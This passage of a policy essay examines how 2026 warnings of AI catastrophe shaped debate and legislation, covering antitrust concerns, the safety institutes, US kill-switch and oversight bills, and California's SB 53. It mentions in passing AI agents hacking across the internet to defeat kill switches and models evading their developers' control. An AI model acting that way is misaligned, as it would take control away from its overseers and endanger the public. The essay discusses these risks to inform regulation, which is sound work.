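Exemptions for small companies don't address the charge that the leading developers want to form a cartel. If two companies each spend billions to keep up with the other, they could agree to spend less and keep the same position relative to each other. They would keep the savings, while their customers would wait longer for better products. American antitrust law normally forbids such agreements between competitors, which is why Amodei wants the government's help.

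Cigarette makers did something similar in 1969, when they told the Senate that they would stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The ban saved the companies money that they had been spending largely to take customers from one another, and broadcasters no longer had to carry as many free anti-smoking messages. Public health campaigners had wanted the ban too, so this is a case of bootleggers and Baptists in which the bootleggers, the cigarette companies, benefited.

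AI developers could gain in the same way, although Anthropic's existing commitments to buy computing might make it hard to cut back. An agreement could also be a reasonable response to real danger, since the race model described earlier shows why a company may be unable to be careful unless its competitors are too. The terms would help show whether the agreement served safety or commercial gain. An agreement about safety tests doesn't need to limit prices or how many customers each company serves, and regulators could forbid both kinds of limit.

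OpenAI's limit on intelligence, by contrast, would stop the leaders first and let weaker developers catch up, so it wouldn't protect OpenAI from them. But once several companies had reached the limit, they would compete on price and convenience instead of intelligence. OpenAI might be comfortable with that because it has an enormous number of ChatGPT users.

### Controls on Chinese competitors

Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would protect American developers from competition, but its complaint that the law would not bind Chinese developers weakens that argument. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only slightly behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, and some Chinese models cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run. A law that slowed American developers but did not bind these competitors would raise Anthropic's costs and not theirs.

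Amodei wants other measures against Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. These measures would cost Anthropic very little and would make it harder for some of its cheapest competitors to improve. Of his proposals, they come closest to raising rivals' costs, but someone who sincerely feared what an authoritarian government might do with superintelligence would ask for them too.

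## How have the warnings, and the charge of hype, changed policy debate?

Amodei's law and every other federal bill meant to prevent an AI catastrophe were still proposals in early December 2026, though American politicians had argued about the danger all autumn. A warning can get a subject discussed, or get certain people invited to speak about it, without getting anything passed, so each effect needs its own evidence.

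### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce, largely to build up Britain's own AI abilities. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce, an investor who had just argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing "the race to God-like AI". In a speech on 26 October Sunak read out the extinction statement, though he added that people needn't lose sleep over it yet.

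The following week Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Kamala Harris, the vice-president, announced an American counterpart.

The prime minister quoted the statement, which is better evidence of its influence than timing alone. But the taskforce's funding came before the statement, so the warnings probably affected the taskforce's work more than Britain's decision to create it.

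Critics of the warnings also got their concerns onto the agenda. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts wrote to Sunak that the summit was ignoring people AI already harmed, such as workers fired by an algorithm. In London, Harris asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm takes away his health cover. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that addressed both kinds of harm. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and directed federal agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms.

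### From safety to security

Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the organisers had replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". US Vice-President JD Vance said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and he later named his own AI plan *Winning the Race*.

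Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither country closed its institute. The British one, which owed its purpose to the alarm of 2023, ran the tests of Mythos described earlier, which provided the best independent check on a company's warning in 2026.

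Critics had feared that talk of extinction would push present harms off official agendas, but the clearest examples of governments dropping those harms came from the turn to security and competition. When the British government renamed its AI institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Trump revoked Biden's order, removing its measures on discrimination along with those on catastrophic risk. In June 2026 he also replaced a Biden directive centred on civil rights and privacy with one ordering military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Rivalry with China would probably have produced the same turn without the extinction claim, though one could argue that the claim contributed by making AI sound like a weapon.

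Officials also acted on security grounds when they took their strongest action against frontier models, restricting exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026. They needed no new law for this, and members of Congress from both parties demanded to know their legal basis. The same month, Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

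### From Coxon's post to Congress

On 4 September 2026, Irwin complained in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that elected representatives were distracted. The Senate was in recess until 14 September. But members of Congress had already proposed most of the bills debated later that month. On 21 July, days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Senator Mark Warner introduced one of them, on testing models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence.

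Coxon's post brought much more attention to these existing proposals. Within a day, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill switch bill, as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

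Coxon doubted that bill's prospects. On 13 September he told NBC that a kill switch would probably work on many systems for now, but might soon fail because a swarm of agents could already have hacked its way across the internet. He suggested letting the leading companies regulate themselves while Congress worked on a longer-term framework, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

By then, senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a broader "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions and could send in government auditors. Reuters, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), could not determine what would count as reasonable. This proposal also had a history, since Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced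 an AI bill together in 2023.

The effort soon slowed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only one week left before its break for the midterm elections. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his own kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul did, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Belmore reported on 1 October that another Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner (*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). The duty-of-care talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

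The table shows how the main proposals stood on 4 December.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency | In the House since 23 July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | Make developers build in a kill switch and leave its use to them | Paul blocked quick passage on 16 September |
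| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Ban it permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Sponsors unveiled it on 23 September; no vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte (Republican) on the July version only | License outside assessors and give the government power to block models | In the House since July; Trahan has published a revision |
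| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the pace of progress | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before a model's release | New in the Senate |

The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to 24tv.ua's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*. These thresholds would exempt small companies, much as the state laws do.

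*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act highest because it is the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement. Under the bill, a federal agency could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency powers, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Amodei was right in September that a swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, the main provisions would come too late.

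Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of an AI law without making one likely. They will have 56 senators, so they need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto by Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final bill should include or whether it should override state laws. House Republicans hoped to pass a bill, which Obernolte co-wrote in the summer, before losing their majority on 3 January (Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

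### The White House accord

The only national agreement reached in September was a voluntary accord that Trump signed on the 29th with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

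Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang signed the accord, although they had argued against a broad slowdown. This suggests that it required little that would slow them down. Signing was close to cheap talk, in the sense explained earlier, until the government gave the companies a task with a deadline. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has since told frontier developers to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. The public can now at least see who has complied. Anthropic had already hired an evaluator, so it has very little left to do to meet the deadline.

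Officials and private litigants also turned to existing laws. In October the Federal Trade Commission used its consumer protection powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent incidents and safeguards, and for their marketing materials. The marketing materials might help it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown.

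### Who got a hearing

On 23 September the United Nations Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026). A week later Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate their whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

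On 5 October Coxon, Kokotajlo and a former DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner, spoke alongside company executives at a New York City Council hearing. Council speaker Julie Menin asked the executives to estimate the probability of the worst case, much as Schumer had asked for p(doom) three years earlier. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would not be "remotely acceptable", according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

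The warnings had therefore also helped critics of the companies get heard, which is evidence against the idea that only executives benefit from such talk. But nearly everyone named here has built AI or runs a company that does. None is named as a worker replaced by software or a person wrongly arrested because of it, although the New York hearing had dozens of other speakers. Someone would have to classify the witnesses at every AI hearing over several years to find out whether talk of extinction keeps such people from being heard.

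People who warn about AI can also get a hearing without setting the agenda. In July Geoffrey Hinton defended regulation before a packed ballroom at the annual meeting of America's state legislators. Hendrix (2026), in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*, had the impression that the lawmakers and their staff mainly wanted government to adopt AI faster.

### Catastrophe as a legal category

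The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on uses of AI that could harm people immediately, such as hiring and lending software. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added duties for general models that pose "systemic risk". The final text mentions models that copy themselves or train other models in the same passage as harmful bias. Lawmakers also kept the rules on hiring and lending, and banned software that reads workers' or pupils' emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. In this law, the danger of catastrophe joined present harms rather than replacing them, although the duties on hiring and lending start later than those on general models.

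California's SB 53 of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Anthropic later used the same thresholds in its draft federal law, which would have overridden SB 53, but the company has since said that it will revise the draft.

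Loss of control has thus become a legal term, but the law's threshold of 50 people, about one in 160 million of the world's population, is far below extinction. This makes the law easier to defend, because a judge can decide whether an accident injured more than 50 people without considering whether AI could end the world, and a sceptic who dismisses talk of extinction could still support it.

California also offers a small test of the distraction hypothesis. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed a bill to stop employers from leaving discipline and firing to software. He signed a new version, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, at the end of a month full of extinction warnings. That month he also signed two bills on AI evaluators and auditors, 13 on children's safety online, seven on data centres and another 12 on AI. The legislature had passed all of these by the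 end of August, so the September warnings can't have affected its decisions. They could have distracted Newsom but evidently didn't, though he vetoed several other bills that unions supported.

Congress has also done more about present harms. In 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed another bill on AI and sexual exploitation, after users of xAI's Grok chatbot produced large numbers of such images (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The House still had to consider it.

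The failure of a bill on present harms is weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract lawmakers from those harms. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centres need. On the 30th the bill got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed, because most Democrats thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Bills on present harms and on catastrophe both failed in the Senate that month, and party politics explains both failures better than a lack of attention does.

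### Money for fellowships and journalism

Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI specialists who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon got most of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation whose ties to Anthropic were described earlier. Critics told Bordelon that the specialists pushed lawmakers to focus on distant dangers and to favour rules that would suit the leading companies. Horizon replied that it was nonpartisan and did not tell the specialists what to advise. Open Philanthropy said that the two organisations were separate.

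AI companies were paying for advisers too. That December, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no influence over the fellows.

The best-known case in journalism is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms such as *Time*. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Tarbell says that funders have no say in what its journalists write. It also publishes Transformer, the newsletter in which Irwin accused Congress of looking elsewhere and in which Hashim and colleagues praised the SAFE AI Act. Readers can easily check their account of what is in the bills against the text, but have more reason to be careful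 with their view that the bills are "an immensely positive sign".

These grants show that people who fear an AI catastrophe have paid to have the subject covered and understood. It is much less clear whether the grants changed any decision, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. A researcher could compare how many bills and hearing questions later came from offices that hosted a fellow and from offices that applied for one but didn't get one.

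### Political uses of the charge of hype

People who accuse AI companies of hype want very different things from the government. On the left, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the companies' alarmism "functions as sophisticated marketing hype". They complain that executives warn of catastrophe while asking for subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight. They want governments to hold the companies accountable, partly by applying existing laws. The 2023 letter to Sunak made a related complaint on behalf of workers and artists. Philip Ball's list of neglected harms, mentioned earlier, includes the theft of copyrighted work.

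Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that any policy to govern "AI" must fail because the term covers too many different things. This is a fair criticism of loose talk, but it doesn't apply to the laws described here. SB 53 identifies models by the computing used to train them, and the No Robo Bosses Act covers particular decisions by employers.

Opponents of regulation use the charge of hype to argue against new rules. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same day, he said existing powers were enough to deal with technology companies.

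His question conflicts with the charge of regulatory capture that Vance made in Paris and Sacks made later, because rules strict enough to bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't protect them. It also fits poorly with the charge of a hoax, because a company has no obvious reason to invent a danger that would lead to its own ruin. A politician who only wants to avoid regulating doesn't need to choose between these arguments, since each is a reason not to regulate.

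The charge of hype could be true even though it is useful to politicians. But showing that a warning is exaggerated doesn't settle whether the government should protect workers instead or do nothing.

### Do repeated warnings cause disbelief?

Each unfulfilled warning might make people less willing to believe the next. There is good evidence of this for tornadoes. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A typical difference in false alarms between areas (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

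People find out within an hour whether a tornado has come, but nobody can yet say that an AI warning about the end of the decade was false. If disbelief in AI warnings builds up, it should do so faster for warnings about a particular model, such as GPT-2, because the public could soon try that model for itself.

Polls show no sign that Americans have stopped listening to warnings about AI. In September 2026, 64 percent told AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But voters could give either answer because of electricity bills. Earlier warnings may also have worn down public belief before the Hugging Face break-in restored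 it. Only a survey that questioned the same people after each new warning could separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-in.

### What text analysis can show

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) tries to explain AI policy by comparing three visions of AI risk, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* represents people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* those who want to speed up AI development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute's research philosophy critics of AI's present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev ask what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much power people have to change course. They conclude that each vision makes its future seem inevitable, which narrows the policies that governments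 consider. On their account, the first group wants central control, the second wants no regulation, and some of the third think reform is futile.

This grouping describes the texts quite well but predicts the events of 2026 less well. Altman and Amodei belong to both of the first two groups, since they fear the technology and race to build it. Trump talks like Andreessen, but his officials restricted two of Anthropic's models. The study also includes no text about national security, which governments have invoked when using the most power over AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev present their work as a snapshot and say only that the visions could enter policy-making.

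Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make stronger claims about influence. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals for papers on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 of the 233 results after removing duplicates and screening the rest. They found that many of these papers define AI by comparing it with people, or credit it with consciousness, and pay little attention to infrastructure, politics and the power of large companies. They also found that bold claims in the papers often lacked support.

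If that is right, it is a serious criticism of the academic literature, but it is weak evidence about lawmakers, who are more likely to have read a newspaper than any of the 81 papers. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but their method excludes these. Their claims about policy come from examples in the introduction, not from the review. One example is SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, not in August as they write.

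Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that Vance's ties to Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. This looks wrong, because Andreessen wrote the text they chose to represent opposition to regulation, and Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about safety. Bengio is a better example of this kind of influence. The European Commission appointed him to help lead work on a code of practice for general models, and the finished code lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. But the law behind the code already mentioned models that copy themselves, so the subject might have come up without him.

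When a speech repeats words from a campaigner's earlier statement, as Sunak's did, text analysis can show that the speaker borrowed them. To show that the words changed a decision, a researcher also needs to know what would have happened without them. Comparing successive drafts of one bill gives better evidence of this than comparing manifestos. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a good case because the first version dates from July and the revision from after the September alarm. According to *Politico*, as cited by Lau and colleagues, she was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which Coxon and Amodei had both put at the centre of their warnings. She was also dropping most of the July version's power to override state laws. But Democrats had won the House in the meantime, so Trahan needed Obernolte's agreement less. The election explains the change on state laws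 at least as well as the warnings do, while the new rules on self-improvement look more like a result of the September alarm.
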